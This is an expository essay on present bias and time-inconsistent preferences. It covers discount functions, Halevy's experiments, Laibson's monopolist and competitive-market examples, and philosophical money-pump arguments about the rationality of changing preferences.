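# How Firms Profit from Present-Biased Customers, and What It Shows About Exploiting Inconsistent Agents

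## Changing preferences over time, and three kinds of loss

A customer joins a gym in January on a contract that costs $60 a month until she cancels. She plans to exercise twice a week, but by March she has stopped going and is still paying the fee. She hasn't hurt her knee or moved house, and the gym has barely changed. On Sunday she still intends to go on Tuesday, but when the day comes she stays at home.

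Economists explain behaviour like hers, at least in part, by present bias, which is extra weight on what happens now, beyond ordinary discounting of the future. Present bias can lead to dynamic inconsistency, which means preferring one plan today and, with no new information, another when the time comes to act. A member who gives up exercise after an operation has new information, so she is not being inconsistent. *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data* (Kocherlakota, 2001) gives an example without new information. Jan, on her way to a bar, would like to sign a contract that limits her to four beers, because she knows that after the fourth she will want a fifth.

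Firms can write contracts that profit from the gap between what a customer plans to do and what she does. Whether she suffers a loss, and what kind, is harder to determine than the gym example suggests. It depends first on how she weighs outcomes at different dates.

### Discount functions

A discount function D(t) is the weight an agent puts on a payoff t periods away, compared with the same payoff now. The agent multiplies each payoff by its weight and adds up the results. Three forms of the function recur in the literature.

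- Exponential: D(t) = δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1. Every extra period of waiting takes off the same proportion.
- Hyperbolic: D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt), with k above 0. The weight falls at the proportional rate k / (1 + kt), which is steep at first and flattens as the delay grows.
- Quasi-hyperbolic: D(0) = 1, and D(t) = β × δ^t for every later period. There is a single drop between now and everything else, and after it the curve is exponential.

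The quasi-hyperbolic form goes back to Phelps and Pollak in 1968. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) use it to separate two things that a single discount rate combines, long-run discounting (δ) and bias towards the present (β). An agent has present bias when β is below 1 and is an ordinary exponential discounter when β = 1.

A customer with β = 0.7 and δ = 1, with time counted in days, is offered $100 today or $120 tomorrow. For simplicity, we assume each dollar gives her one unit of utility on the day she receives it. Tomorrow's $120 is worth 0.7 × 120 = $84 to her today, so she takes the $100. She is then offered $100 in 30 days or $120 in 31. Both sums are in the future, so the 0.7 applies to both. They are worth $70 and $84 to her today, and she chooses the $120. The table compares her with two other customers, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25 and an exponential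 discounter with δ = 0.8.

| Value today, in dollars | $100 today | $120 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $120 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.7, δ = 1) | 100 | 84 | 70 | 84 |
| Hyperbolic (k = 0.25) | 100 | 96 | 11.76 | 13.71 |
| Exponential (δ = 0.8) | 100 | 96 | 0.124 | 0.119 |

If, after thirty days, the quasi-hyperbolic customer still weighs "now" and "tomorrow" as she did at the start, she takes the $100 that she had planned to pass up. It is available at once, and the $120 is again worth $84 to her. Any later sum between $100 and about $143 (100 divided by 0.7) would produce the same reversal. The hyperbolic customer also reverses, but a little earlier, when the $100 is one day away.

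The exponential customer is far more impatient than either of them. He values $100 a month from now at about 12 cents. But he takes the sooner sum in both comparisons, and when day 30 comes he does what he said he would do. The quasi-hyperbolic customer, with δ = 1, is perfectly patient between any two future dates. She would wait a year for one extra cent, as long as the year had not yet begun. An agent is impatient if it gives the future little weight, and dynamically inconsistent if the relative weight it gives two dates changes as they come closer, so it can be either one without the other.

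The same arithmetic applies to effort. O'Donoghue and Rabin's example is a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours, but on the morning of 1 April most people are apt to put the work off. Suppose a gym customer's workout takes 10 units of effort on the day and brings 12 units of health later. On Sunday, she values Tuesday's workout at 0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4, so she plans to go. On Tuesday, she values it at 0.7 × 12 − 10 = −1.6, so she doesn't go.

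### Why one day's answers cannot prove a reversal

The step from the table to day 30 assumed that the customer applies the same curve afresh on the later date. Strotz (1955) made that assumption explicit in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the paper that opened the subject. He wrote the discount function as λ(t − τ), where t is the date of the payoff and τ is the date of the choice, so the whole curve moves forward as τ advances. Strotz gave two reasons why he might put a special weight on drinking champagne next 26 September. The weight stays the same as the day approaches if he gives it because the day is his birthday, but it will change, probably upwards, if he gives it because the day is a certain distance away.

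Strotz derived his main result from the sliding curve. A person who keeps reconsidering will confirm the original plan, whatever the payoffs, only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k (the δ above), which is exponential discounting. Suppose that in 1956 someone plans how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958, based on the relative weight of those two years. When 1957 arrives, they face the same choice again, and they will stick to the plan only if a one-year delay reduces the weight by the same proportion whether it starts now or a year from now. Only exponential weights have that property at every delay.

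So a hyperbolic discount curve produces a reversal if people always measure delays from the current date. An experimenter who questions people on a single day can observe the curve but has to assume that they would apply the same curve on later days. *Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) separates these ideas into three properties, which are easiest to state using the $100 and the $120.

- Stationarity: on any one date, pushing both payments back by the same delay leaves the preference between them unchanged.
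- Time invariance: the choice between $100 now and $120 tomorrow comes out the same on day 30 as on day 0.
- Time consistency: the choice between $100 on day 30 and $120 on day 31 comes out the same whether the customer makes it on day 0 or on day 30.

Any two of these imply the third. Suppose a customer satisfies time invariance and time consistency, and on day 0 she takes $100 now over $120 tomorrow. Time invariance means she would make the same choice on day 30. Time consistency then means that on day 0 she already prefers $100 on day 30 to $120 on day 31, as stationarity requires. So someone who violates stationarity, as the quasi-hyperbolic customer does in the table, must violate at least one of the other two. We cannot tell which from her answers on day 0. When day 30 comes, she may again prefer the immediate $100 and break her plan, or she may have become more patient and keep it.

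Halevy tested how often choices made in one session fail to show whether people will keep to their plans. First-year students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 and a sum of $99 to $110 one week later. In week 0 they made these choices for $100 paid immediately and for $100 paid in week 4. In week 4 they made the second set of choices again, when the $100 was immediate. Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 25 had stationary preferences in week 0 but later departed from their earlier choice. Another 15 violated stationarity in week 0 but kept to their choice. A firm that used the one-session test to identify customers who will break their plans would have been wrong about 40 of the 117. Ignoring switches of a single dollar changes the two groups only slightly, to 24 and 14.

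Only 37 of the 61 inconsistent students became less patient as the payment came near, as present bias predicts, and a split that even could be due to chance. Some of the inconsistency probably came from changes in how much cash students had. Of the 25 students who took every immediate payment on one of the two lists with an immediate $100, only 4 were equally impatient on both occasions, as one would expect if they were short of money in some weeks and not in others. It is also unclear how far choices about money bear on the behavior of a gym's customers. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found inconsistency when people allocated effort and consistency when they allocated money. Halevy attributes this contrast to their design, in which people made the early decisions in a laboratory and the later ones online.

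Uncertainty about whether a reward will arrive can bend the discount curve even if the customer has no preference for the present. Suppose she thinks the person offering the money is equally likely to be reliable, and certain to pay, or unreliable, with a 50% chance of vanishing each day. The $120 due tomorrow then arrives with probability 0.75 and is worth $90, so she takes the $100 today. If both payments are a month away, an unreliable payer will almost certainly have vanished by then, so both depend on whether the payer is reliable. The $100 is then worth about $50 and the $120 about $60, so she prefers to wait. A quasi-hyperbolic customer would make the same two choices. But if the offer still stands on day 30, this customer has learned that the payer is reliable, and she waits for the $120 as planned. Halevy suggests that some of the 15 students who kept their plans may similarly have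 distrusted the experimenter at first.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives the general version. If each possible hazard γ would produce exponential discounting, and the agent averages over a Gamma distribution of hazards with mean m and shape n, the discount function is D(t) = (1 + mt/n)^(−n). With n = 1, this is the hyperbola above, with m in place of k. The curve flattens because the terms for high hazards decay early, leaving the low hazards to dominate the average at long delays.

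Preferences can also look reversed for a reason unrelated to risk. In the blog post *Time consistency and stationarity*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who enjoys wine now and then but never two days running. He had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so he wants a glass today. He knows that he will have one in nine days, so he does not want one in ten. His preferences violate stationarity, but on day 10 he still agrees with what he wanted at the start. Schwarz objects that Halevy's time invariance ignores what comes before and after the date in question, and so tacitly assumes that each day's consumption is valued separately. Halevy says in a footnote that he imposes no such restriction. Schwarz seems to be right about the wine case, though his objection has less force for one-off cash payments than for things like wine or exercise, where having some yesterday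 affects how much one wants today.

### What the customer expects of herself

Whether a contract can exploit a reversal depends heavily on whether the customer foresees it. Economists write β̂ ("beta-hat") for the β that an agent believes her future selves will have. A naive agent expects to have no present bias later, so β̂ = 1. A sophisticated agent predicts her future bias correctly, so β̂ = β. A partly naive agent expects some present bias, but less than she will have, so β̂ lies between β and 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin mostly analyze the two extremes, but say that people seem to show elements of both.

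The gym customer would need a β of at least 10/12, about 0.83, to get herself to a workout. If she is naive, she signs up expecting to go, but if she is sophisticated, she knows she won't, and either declines or looks for a commitment contract, an agreement that restricts or penalises her own later choices, like the one Jan wants for her beers. Strotz called binding oneself in this way precommitment. He also described a more modest response, consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will carry out.

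### Sure loss, overpayment and long-run loss

Decision theorists have traditionally tested for inconsistency with a money pump, which economists also call a Dutch book. This is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when it is offered, that together leave her with less of something, and no more of anything, than if she had refused them all. Such an outcome is called a sure loss. For example, a naive customer who is due $100 on day 30 might pay $1 today to receive $120 on day 31 instead, then switch back when day 30 comes. She would end up with the same $100 she was originally due, having lost the $1 she paid to switch.

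Overpayment, a weaker charge, means paying more than an available alternative would have cost for the same use. A member who pays $60 for a month in which she goes three times, at a gym that sells single visits for $12, has overpaid by $24. She still got three workouts, which she would not have had if she had refused every offer. Overpayment also doesn't by itself show present bias, since people also overpay because they misjudge prices or forget to cancel.

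The customer who never goes at all is a borderline case between a sure loss and an overpayment. It is safer to call hers an overpayment of the whole $60 fee. Although she has less money and no workouts, she could have walked in on any day that month, and someone with no present bias might pay for that option and end up not using it.

A long-run loss leaves the agent worse off as judged by its own preferences with the present bias removed (β set to 1). The customer who takes $100 on day 30 when she could have had $120 on day 31 loses $20 by this measure. Someone who skips a run in the park also suffers a long-run loss, even though nobody profits from it.

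Setting β to 1 means deciding which of the customer's preferences count. On day 30 she values the $100 at 100 and the $120 at 84, so by her preferences that day she gains 16 by taking the $100. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, report that the long-run standard had become usual in work on quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and they call economists "somewhat cavalier" about adopting such criteria. Economists ordinarily infer what people want from what they choose, and that would include her choice on day 30. Bernheim and Rangel also see a political danger in setting choices aside, because a government allowed to overrule a smoker in the name of her true interests could try to do the same with her reading or religion.

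O'Donoghue and Rabin defend the long-run view as the natural one in most situations because it reflects how a fully informed person would now want to behave in the future. They concede in the same footnote that welfare comparisons are problematic in principle when a person's preferences at different times disagree. Strotz had earlier taken a similar view on practical grounds. He would trust Mr Smith to divide his resources between the Mr Smith of 1960 and the Mr Smith of 1970, so long as neither date was close. This makes sense in the quasi-hyperbolic model, because β multiplies every future payoff equally and so cancels out when those payoffs are compared with each other.

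Bernheim and Rangel make a more formal argument by treating the person on each date as a separate self and adding up the selves' preferences. On the choice between day 30 and day 31, the thirty selves of days 0 to 29 all rank the $120 higher, and only the self of day 30 disagrees. They show that, over a long enough horizon, a large class of aggregation rules comes close to the β = 1 standard. The argument assumes that any single self's influence shrinks towards zero as the number of selves grows. Someone might reject this assumption because they think the self who must make the effort today deserves a fixed share of the influence, however many earlier selves made plans for her, and it isn't obvious that this objection is wrong.

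The alternatives also have problems. One could call an outcome better only when no self objects to it. This respects every self, but it usually leaves the analyst unable to rank the outcomes. For example, the self of day 30 objects to the $120 and the earlier selves object to the $100. Gul and Pesendorfer deny that there are rival selves. In their model, a person cares about the options on the menu as well as the one she picks, because resisting temptation is unpleasant. Jan might then pay to have the fifth beer taken off the menu and still approve, in advance, of drinking it if it stays on. Her preferences never change, so drinking it wrongs no earlier self. Strotz compared the person over time to a line of brothers who each control the family estate in turn, and he thought the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

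A sure loss is a loss whether we judge it by the customer's preferences on day 0 or on day 30. The customer's preference about the $120 changes between those days, but on both days they would rather have the $100 than the same $100 minus a dollar.

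## How a seller can leave a naive agent with less of everything

The customer who pays $1 to wait for the $120, then switches back to the $100, ends up $1 poorer. A seller who knew her preferences could choose offers that made her lose more. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, works out the best offers such a seller could make to a naive agent and finds that the agent's loss depends on whether the seller has competitors.

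### Two offers from a monopolist

Laibson's agent lives for three days and consumes a single good. She starts with claims to 3 units on day 1, 2 units on day 2 and 1 unit on day 3, or (3, 2, 1) for short. Consuming c units on a day gives her a utility of ln c, the natural logarithm of c, so each further unit adds less than the one before. Her β is ½ and her δ is 1, which gives her a different way of ranking consumption plans each day:

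- Day 1: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)
- Day 2: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃
- Day 3: ln c₃

On day 1 she weighs days 2 and 3 equally, but on day 2 she gives day 3 half the weight of day 2. Because she is naive, she expects on day 1 that she will still rank plans by ln c₂ + ln c₃ on day 2.

A monopolist makes the agent a take-it-or-leave-it offer on day 1 and another on day 2. Each time, he chooses the bundle with the fewest total units that she will accept in exchange for what she holds. With logarithmic utility, that bundle divides consumption in proportion to the weight she puts on each day. On day 1 her weights are 2:1:1 across the three days, and on day 2 they are 2:1 across the remaining two.

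| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| After the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |

She is exactly indifferent between accepting and refusing each offer, so adding a tiny amount to either would make her strictly prefer it. On day 1, her endowment is worth ln 3 + ½(ln 2 + ln 1) = 1.445 to her, and the first offer is worth the same, 1.069 + ½(0.376 + 0.376) = 1.445. On day 2, she holds 1.46 units for each remaining day, worth 0.376 + ½(0.376) = 0.564, and the second offer is also worth 0.607 − ½(0.086) = 0.564.

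She finishes with less on every day than she had at the start, so this is a sure loss. The monopolist has taken about 0.33 of her 6 units, and he comes out ahead on each of the three days (by 0.09, 0.16 and 0.08 units), so he doesn't need a way to store the good. She gives up a little in each trade. The first moves some of her consumption from day 2 to day 3, because on day 1 she wants to consume equal amounts on those days. The second moves much of it back, because on day 2 she no longer wants that.

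Telling her about both offers in advance would not protect her, because on day 1 she would judge the second offer by the preferences she expects to have on day 2. By those preferences, keeping 1.46 and 1.46 is worth 0.752 and the offer is worth only 0.521, so she would be wrongly confident that she will turn it down.

### Why a sophisticated agent keeps her endowment

Suppose the agent has the same preferences but predicts them correctly. She knows that whatever she has at the start of day 2, she will accept a trade that leaves her with twice as much on day 2 as on day 3. Any offer on day 1 therefore leads to a final bundle of the form (c₁, 2c, c), and she judges the offer by that bundle.

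For her to accept, it must be worth at least as much to her as (3, 2, 1):

ln c₁ + ½(ln 2c + ln c) ≥ ln 3 + ½(ln 2 + ln 1)

This simplifies to c₁ × c ≥ 3. The monopolist wants to make the total, c₁ + 3c, as small as possible. But the product of c₁ and 3c must be at least 9, and two positive numbers with a product of at least 9 add up to at least 6. They add up to 6 only if both are 3, which means c₁ = 3 and c = 1. The bundle she already has is therefore the one with the smallest total that she will accept, so the monopolist has nothing to gain from her.

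### What competition changes

If other traders could enter the market, a rival could offer the naive agent (3, 1.5, 1.5) on day 1 and break even, since he would give 6 units for 6. She would much prefer his offer to the monopolist's. On day 2, competition would let her trade the remaining (1.5, 1.5) for (2, 1). She would end with (3, 2, 1), the same bundle she started with, and nobody would have profited from her change of plans.

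Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that no consumer in a competitive economy takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. This protects naive agents as well as sophisticated ones. The theorem assumes that preferences are time-separable, meaning that the utility an agent gets from one day's consumption doesn't depend on what she consumes on other days. It also assumes that agents know current and future prices and that those prices stay fixed.

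At fixed market prices, every trade swaps bundles of equal value, so trading cannot change the value of what the agent holds. A bundle with less of everything is worth less than her endowment, so she could end up with one only by leaving some of her wealth unspent. With ordinary preferences, she has no reason to do that.

If her utilities are not separable, an agent who foresees her later choices may have a reason to throw away wealth. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) adapts an example in which an agent cares on day 1 only about c₃, but on day 2 maximises ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, with α between 0 and 1. Suppose α is ½, every unit costs 1, and she consumes nothing on day 1. If she reaches day 2 with 0.5 to spend, she saves all of it for day 3. Above that, the more she has, the less she saves, so she saves 0.25 if she has 0.75 and nothing if she has 1. If she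 starts with (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and foresees this, her best move on day 1 is to throw away half her wealth, and she ends with (0, 0, 0.5). With separable utilities of the usual shape, having more wealth on day 2 would lead her to consume more on both remaining days, so she would gain nothing on day 1 by destroying wealth.

Selden and Wei give another condition, which doesn't require separability. They call a plan effectively consistent if naive and sophisticated agents would consume the same amounts at all prices, and if someone with a single, unchanging utility function would also have chosen it. In a market, an agent with such a plan spends all her wealth, as a person with stable tastes would, so she cannot suffer a sure loss. They show that two families of preferences meet the condition. In one, the agent's day-1 spending doesn't depend on later prices, and day-1 consumption scales the later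 amounts by the same factor. In the other, utility is additive and linear in c₃.

Laibson's agent belongs to the first family. By Selden and Wei's formula, she behaves in a market like a person who always maximises ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃. Given 6 units at equal prices, this person chooses (3, 2, 1) on day 1 and sticks to it. A monopolist could tell the two apart because he can pump only Laibson's agent, but someone who saw only their consumption could not. Selden and Wei state that effective consistency does not protect an agent from carefully chosen trades outside a market. The match also depends on logarithmic utility. With most other utility functions of the same general type, naive and sophisticated plans diverge and no single utility function accounts for them.

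If competition prevents money pumps, inconsistent consumers can survive in large numbers without anyone seeing a pump. These results therefore weaken an inference economists once drew freely, that such consumers are rare or hardly matter to the economy. As Laibson puts it, economists argued either that money pumps would bankrupt these consumers, or that money pumps are rare in practice, so the preferences behind them must be rare too.

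It is less clear how far this protection extends to real markets. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that transaction costs make money pumps plausible, but only for agents with wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour. For example, the naive agent trades from (3, 2, 1) to (3, 1.5, 1.5) and back. If she pays a small fee for each trade, she ends up where she started minus two fees. A sophisticated agent knows she would trade back, so she doesn't make the first trade.

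The assumption about prices can also fail. Suppose everyone is a copy of Laibson's naive agent with an endowment of (3, 2, 1), and they can trade only with one another. On day 1, prices must imply that a unit on day 3 costs 2 units on day 2, or people would want to move consumption between those days. On day 2, their preferences change and the price falls to 1. Naive agents can therefore be wrong about future prices as well as about their own future preferences. Selden and Wei find the same kind of price gap in their own model of naive agents. The gap isn't a money pump in itself, since each agent here still consumes her endowment. Contracts with hidden fees or long terms raise further problems that a market for a single good leaves out.

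### Trade that makes every self worse off

Even a market that meets all the assumptions can do harm. Laibson changes the endowment to (2.5, 2, 1.5) and keeps everything else the same. The agent still has 6 units, so competitive trade again takes her to (3, 2, 1). She has gained half a unit on day 1 and lost half a unit on day 3. That isn't a sure loss, because she has more of something. But each of her three selves would rather have kept the endowment:

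| Utility to the self of | Endowment (2.5, 2, 1.5) | After trade (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1.466 | 1.445 |
| Day 2 | 0.896 | 0.693 |
| Day 3 | 0.405 | 0 |

If she is naive, she gets there in two trades. On day 1 she trades for (3, 1.5, 1.5), which would be worth 1.504 to her if she kept to it. On day 2 she trades half a unit of day 3 for half a unit of day 2, which leaves her with a loss instead of the gain she expected.

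It's more surprising that a sophisticated agent ends up with the same outcome. She trades on day 1, even though she knows the outcome will be worse than what she has, because she can't keep what she has. If she leaves (2.5, 2, 1.5) alone, her day-2 self will trade the remaining 3.5 units for 2.33 on day 2 and 1.17 on day 3. That outcome is worth 1.417 to her day-1 self, less than the 1.445 she gets by trading now. Since her day-2 self will have access to the market, the best she can do is consume a little more on day 1.

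The agent's selves all agree that she should have kept her endowment, so an analyst can reach that conclusion without settling the dispute over whose preferences should count.

A competitive market could sell the agent a commitment contract that could fix the problem, but Laibson is cautious about this. The agent would have to be sophisticated enough to want the contract, and it would have to allow for all the accidents that a three-day model leaves out. It would fail if a third party could offer her a way around it. The chance that signing was a mistake would also have to be low, because she couldn't reverse the contract.

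### From being exploitable to being irrational

Philosophers have used money pumps to argue for something stronger, that the preferences behind them are irrational. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, separates two claims that people tend to run together. The first is that an agent with certain preferences is open to exploitation, and the second is that this vulnerability shows the preferences to be irrational. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends both and lists the assumptions they need. Leaving out some technical conditions, the argument goes like this:

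1. There is a possible situation in which an agent with these preferences, who knows in advance what offers are coming and chooses rationally each time, pays for something she could have kept for free.
2. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
3. If a combination of preferences forces an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation.
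4. So the preferences are irrational.

The third premise rests on the idea that an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on whether it is lucky enough to avoid an exploiter. The Laibson–Yariv theorem is important for consumers, but it therefore doesn't affect this argument. Competition makes a loss less likely, while the argument depends only on a monopolist being possible.

Gustafsson's main example, which goes back to the 1950s, involves a new professor choosing between three contracts. He prefers A (full professor, $5,000) to B (associate, $5,500), B to C (assistant, $6,000), and C to A. He starts with A. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each of three swaps, first A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The professor ends up with his original contract and is $60 poorer.

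Gustafsson's arguments concern an agent whose preferences conflict with one another at a single time and stay the same over time. They don't automatically carry over to a present-biased agent, whose preferences are consistent on any one day but conflict with her preferences the next day.

The first premise also requires the agent to know what she is facing. Gustafsson, following Schwartz, accepts that being exploited by someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. Laibson's monopolist knows how the naive agent will rank plans on day 2, but the agent doesn't. So her loss seems to show that she has a false belief about herself. It's much less clear that it shows anything wrong with present bias, since a sophisticated agent with identical preferences loses nothing to the same monopolist. A case against present bias itself would require exploiting an agent who understands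 the whole scheme in advance.

### Can foresight stop the pump?

For a long time many philosophers thought that no one could do that, even to the professor, because an agent with foresight can use backward induction, which means predicting the last choice first and working back to the present. At the dean's third offer, the professor would pay to swap B for A. So at the second offer he can see that accepting B would leave him with A and less money, which he likes less than C, and he refuses. At the first offer he can see that accepting will leave him with C, which he prefers to the contract he started with, so he pays his $20 and makes no further trades.

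Rabinowicz had argued in print that foresight would stop the pump, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a version that it doesn't stop, in which the exploiter keeps repeating offers that the agent has refused. This version assumes that the agent trusts herself to choose rationally later, even after acting irrationally, and it's hard to see why she should. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz remove that assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*.

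In their scheme, which Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the exploiter asks for the money first. The dean starts by offering to let the professor keep A for $20, with no further offers if he pays. If he refuses, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A, at no charge, and if he refuses that, C in exchange for A. The professor reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave him with C, and since he prefers B to C, he would take B. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave him with B, and since he prefers keeping A to having B, even at a cost of $20, he pays for the contract he already has. Because paying ends the offers, he never has to consider how he would act after a mistake.

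A similar scheme works on a sophisticated agent with present bias. Suppose the earlier customer, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1, is due $120 on day 31. A dealer plans to offer her $100 for it on day 30. On day 0 he tells her this and offers to stay away for $1. She knows that on day 30 she would take the $100. On day 0 she values that $100 at $70 and the $120 at $84, so she pays. If she had refused both offers, she would have received the $120 and kept her dollar.

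By the definition used so far, this is a sure loss, and she accepts it knowingly. This is consistent with Laibson's result. His sophisticated agent holds twice as much for day 2 as for day 3, the split her day-2 self prefers, so nobody can charge her for protection from that self.

With this scheme, the dealer could get at most $14 from her on day 0, whereas he would make $20 if he waited and bought her claim on day 30. The lower return doesn't affect the argument, because the first premise requires only that the situation be possible.

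The second premise looks weaker here than it did with the dean. The customer pays a dollar and ends up with $119 instead of $100, which many people would call a sensible commitment contract. One might object that she never had a real option of keeping both the $120 and the dollar, because on day 0 she couldn't make her later self refuse the $100. Gustafsson considers the same objection on behalf of the professor. He agrees that the first choice may be rational given the preferences, but replies that the argument targets the preferences themselves, because they put the better outcome out of reach. That seems right for the professor. But the present-biased customer has some of the relevant preferences on day 0 and others on day 30, and the dispute is over whether these form a single combination that one could call irrational.

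### Resolute choice

She could also be resolute, which means carrying out the plan she adopted even when her preferences have changed. Selden and Wei take this usage from Machina and McClennen. A resolute customer refuses the dealer on day 0, refuses him again on day 30 and collects her $120. Laibson's naive agent, if she were resolute, would still make the first trade but would refuse the second. She would finish with (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), which is not a sure loss because she would have more on day 3 than she started with.

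Gustafsson thinks this stops looking attractive once someone explains how it works. She might follow the plan even though, all things considered, she now prefers not to. He calls that plainly irrational, because the plan may have served her ends when she made it but no longer does on day 30. Or adopting the plan might change her preferences, so that on day 30 she wants to wait. In that case she avoids exploitation by getting rid of her present bias, which does not show that present bias is rational.

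Third, adopting the plan might make her unable to depart from it. Gustafsson doubts that planning works this way, and points out that the ability to bind herself would be an extra option that the original problem didn't include. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni similarly criticizes people who treat their intentions as commitments, because someone who could still decide otherwise hasn't secured the benefits of being committed.

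Finally, she might care about sticking to plans for its own sake. Then on day 30 she chooses between $100 with a broken plan and $120 with a kept one, and she may well prefer the second. Gustafsson replies that merely having decided to do something gives her no reason to do it now.

 

People who have given up smoking often do treat a past resolution as a reason, and they do better for it by the standards they hold on most days. On Gustafsson's view, they are making a mistake even when it keeps them off cigarettes. Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute agent escapes exploitation, but he denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute, because he thinks it applies to actions one at a time and not to the whole course of them. He separately doubts that exploitability alone proves anyone irrational. To support this doubt, he compares the professor's kind of preferences with beliefs that are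 out of line with what the person expects to believe later, which a persistent bookmaker can also exploit.

### Has any single self made a mistake?

In *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, Hedden (2015) discusses people who can foresee that their desires will ruin them. He defends time-slice rationality, the view that all the basic requirements of rationality concern what a person believes, wants and does at a single time. On this view, a conflict between a person's preferences on Sunday and on Tuesday doesn't violate any basic requirement of rationality, just as a conflict between two people's preferences doesn't.

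On this view, Laibson's example contains a loss but perhaps no irrational preference. The day-1 self accepted a bundle that she valued as highly as her endowment, the day-2 self did the same with what she had inherited, and the day-3 self consumed what was left. If any of them made a mistake, it was the day-1 self, who forecast day 2 wrongly, and that is a fault she has at a particular time. The customer who pays the dealer $1 makes no false forecast.

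Gustafsson accepts part of this. He holds that if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices must be irrational. A rule against only the series could not guide anyone, since people can act only at particular moments. This principle doesn't weaken the money-pump argument against the professor, because he holds his cyclic preferences all at once, and those preferences can be what is irrational. But it does weaken the argument against the present-biased customer. Her preferences are rational on both day 0 and day 30, and each choice is reasonable given her preferences that day, so the principle implies that her series of choices is not irrational.

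One can resist this by arguing that a person can be irrational over a stretch of time without being irrational at any moment in it, a view of Sergio Tenenbaum's that Andreou discusses. The gym member may be an example. No single missed Tuesday makes much difference to her health, and she may have a fair reason to stay at home each time, but by the end of the year she has paid $720 and is no fitter. If her aim was to get fit, it seems odd to say that she pursued it rationally all year, but it seems just as odd to pick one Tuesday as the day she stopped being rational.

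## Naive, partly naive and sophisticated agents

The monopolist in Laibson's example could profit only from an agent who misjudged her own later choices, so foresight protected agents from exploitation. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that foresight can also leave an agent worse off. In their examples, the agent has to do something exactly once, on one of four dates. There is no seller, so any loss comes from her own timing.

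### A report to write

Someone goes to the cinema every Saturday. The next four films are a mediocre one, a good one, a great one and one with Johnny Depp. She values them at 3, 5, 8 and 13, respectively. She must spend one of these Saturdays writing a report for work, and miss that day's film. The report brings the same benefit later whenever she writes it, so only the value of the missed film matters. Her β is ½ and her δ is 1.

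With no present bias, she would write it on the first Saturday, at a cost of 3.

If she is naive, she compares that 3 with the loss from missing the good film next week, which today feels like ½ × 5 = 2.5. So she goes to the cinema and plans to write the report in a week. On the second Saturday, she compares a loss of 5 now with one next week that feels like ½ × 8 = 4, so she puts the report off again. On the third, she compares 8 with ½ × 13 = 6.5 and puts it off once more. She misses the Depp film, which until the third week she had expected to see.

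A sophisticated agent works backwards. She knows that on the third Saturday she would put the report off, so if she doesn't write it on the second, she will miss the Depp film. On the second Saturday she values that loss at 6.5, more than the 5 she would lose by writing the report that day, so she will write it then. Knowing this, she puts it off on the first Saturday and ends up losing 5.

A partly naive agent with β̂ above 0.625 wrongly expects that she would write the report on the third Saturday if she hadn't done so already, and she delays until the fourth, as the naive agent does. She behaves like the sophisticated agent only if β̂ is below about 0.615. Between these two values, she writes it straight away. So she has to recognise about three quarters of her bias before that awareness helps her here.

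### When foresight makes things worse

Now suppose she has no report to write, but has a coupon for one film and can't afford a second. The same films are now immediate rewards instead of immediate costs. Without present bias, she would wait for the Depp film.

The naive agent passes up the first two films because she expects to see the Depp film, which is worth 6.5 to her in advance. On the third Saturday the great film is worth 8, so she sees it instead. The sophisticated agent foresees that she would do the same on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday, waiting would therefore get her only the great film, worth ½ × 8 = 4 to her at that point, so she would take the good film, worth 5. On the first Saturday, then, waiting would get her only the good film, worth ½ × 5 = 2.5, so she takes the mediocre one, worth 3.

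| Agent | Writes the report | Cost | Uses the coupon | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Week 1 | 3 | Week 4 | 13 |
| Sophisticated | Week 2 | 5 | Week 1 | 3 |
| Naive | Week 4 | 13 | Week 3 | 8 |

Even on the first Saturday, the sophisticated agent prefers the naive agent's outcome, which she values at 4, to the 3 she takes. She can't get it because she doesn't believe she would hold out long enough.

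A much smaller bias can do serious harm in the same way. Suppose no cost or reward is larger than X. A sophisticated agent who faces an immediate cost puts the task off only if β(v′ − c′) > βv − c, where v and c are the benefit and cost of acting now, and v′ and c′ are those on the date when she knows she will act. This means her long-run loss from waiting, (v − c) − (v′ − c′), must be less than c(1 − β)/β, which is at most 11% of X when β = 0.9. A naive agent can lose close to 2X if there are enough dates, because she can make the same small mistake many times, each time thinking it is the last. With immediate rewards, the naive agent can lose at most 11% of X, but the sophisticated agent can lose nearly 2X, because expecting to give in on one date leads her to give in on the date before, and so on back to the first.

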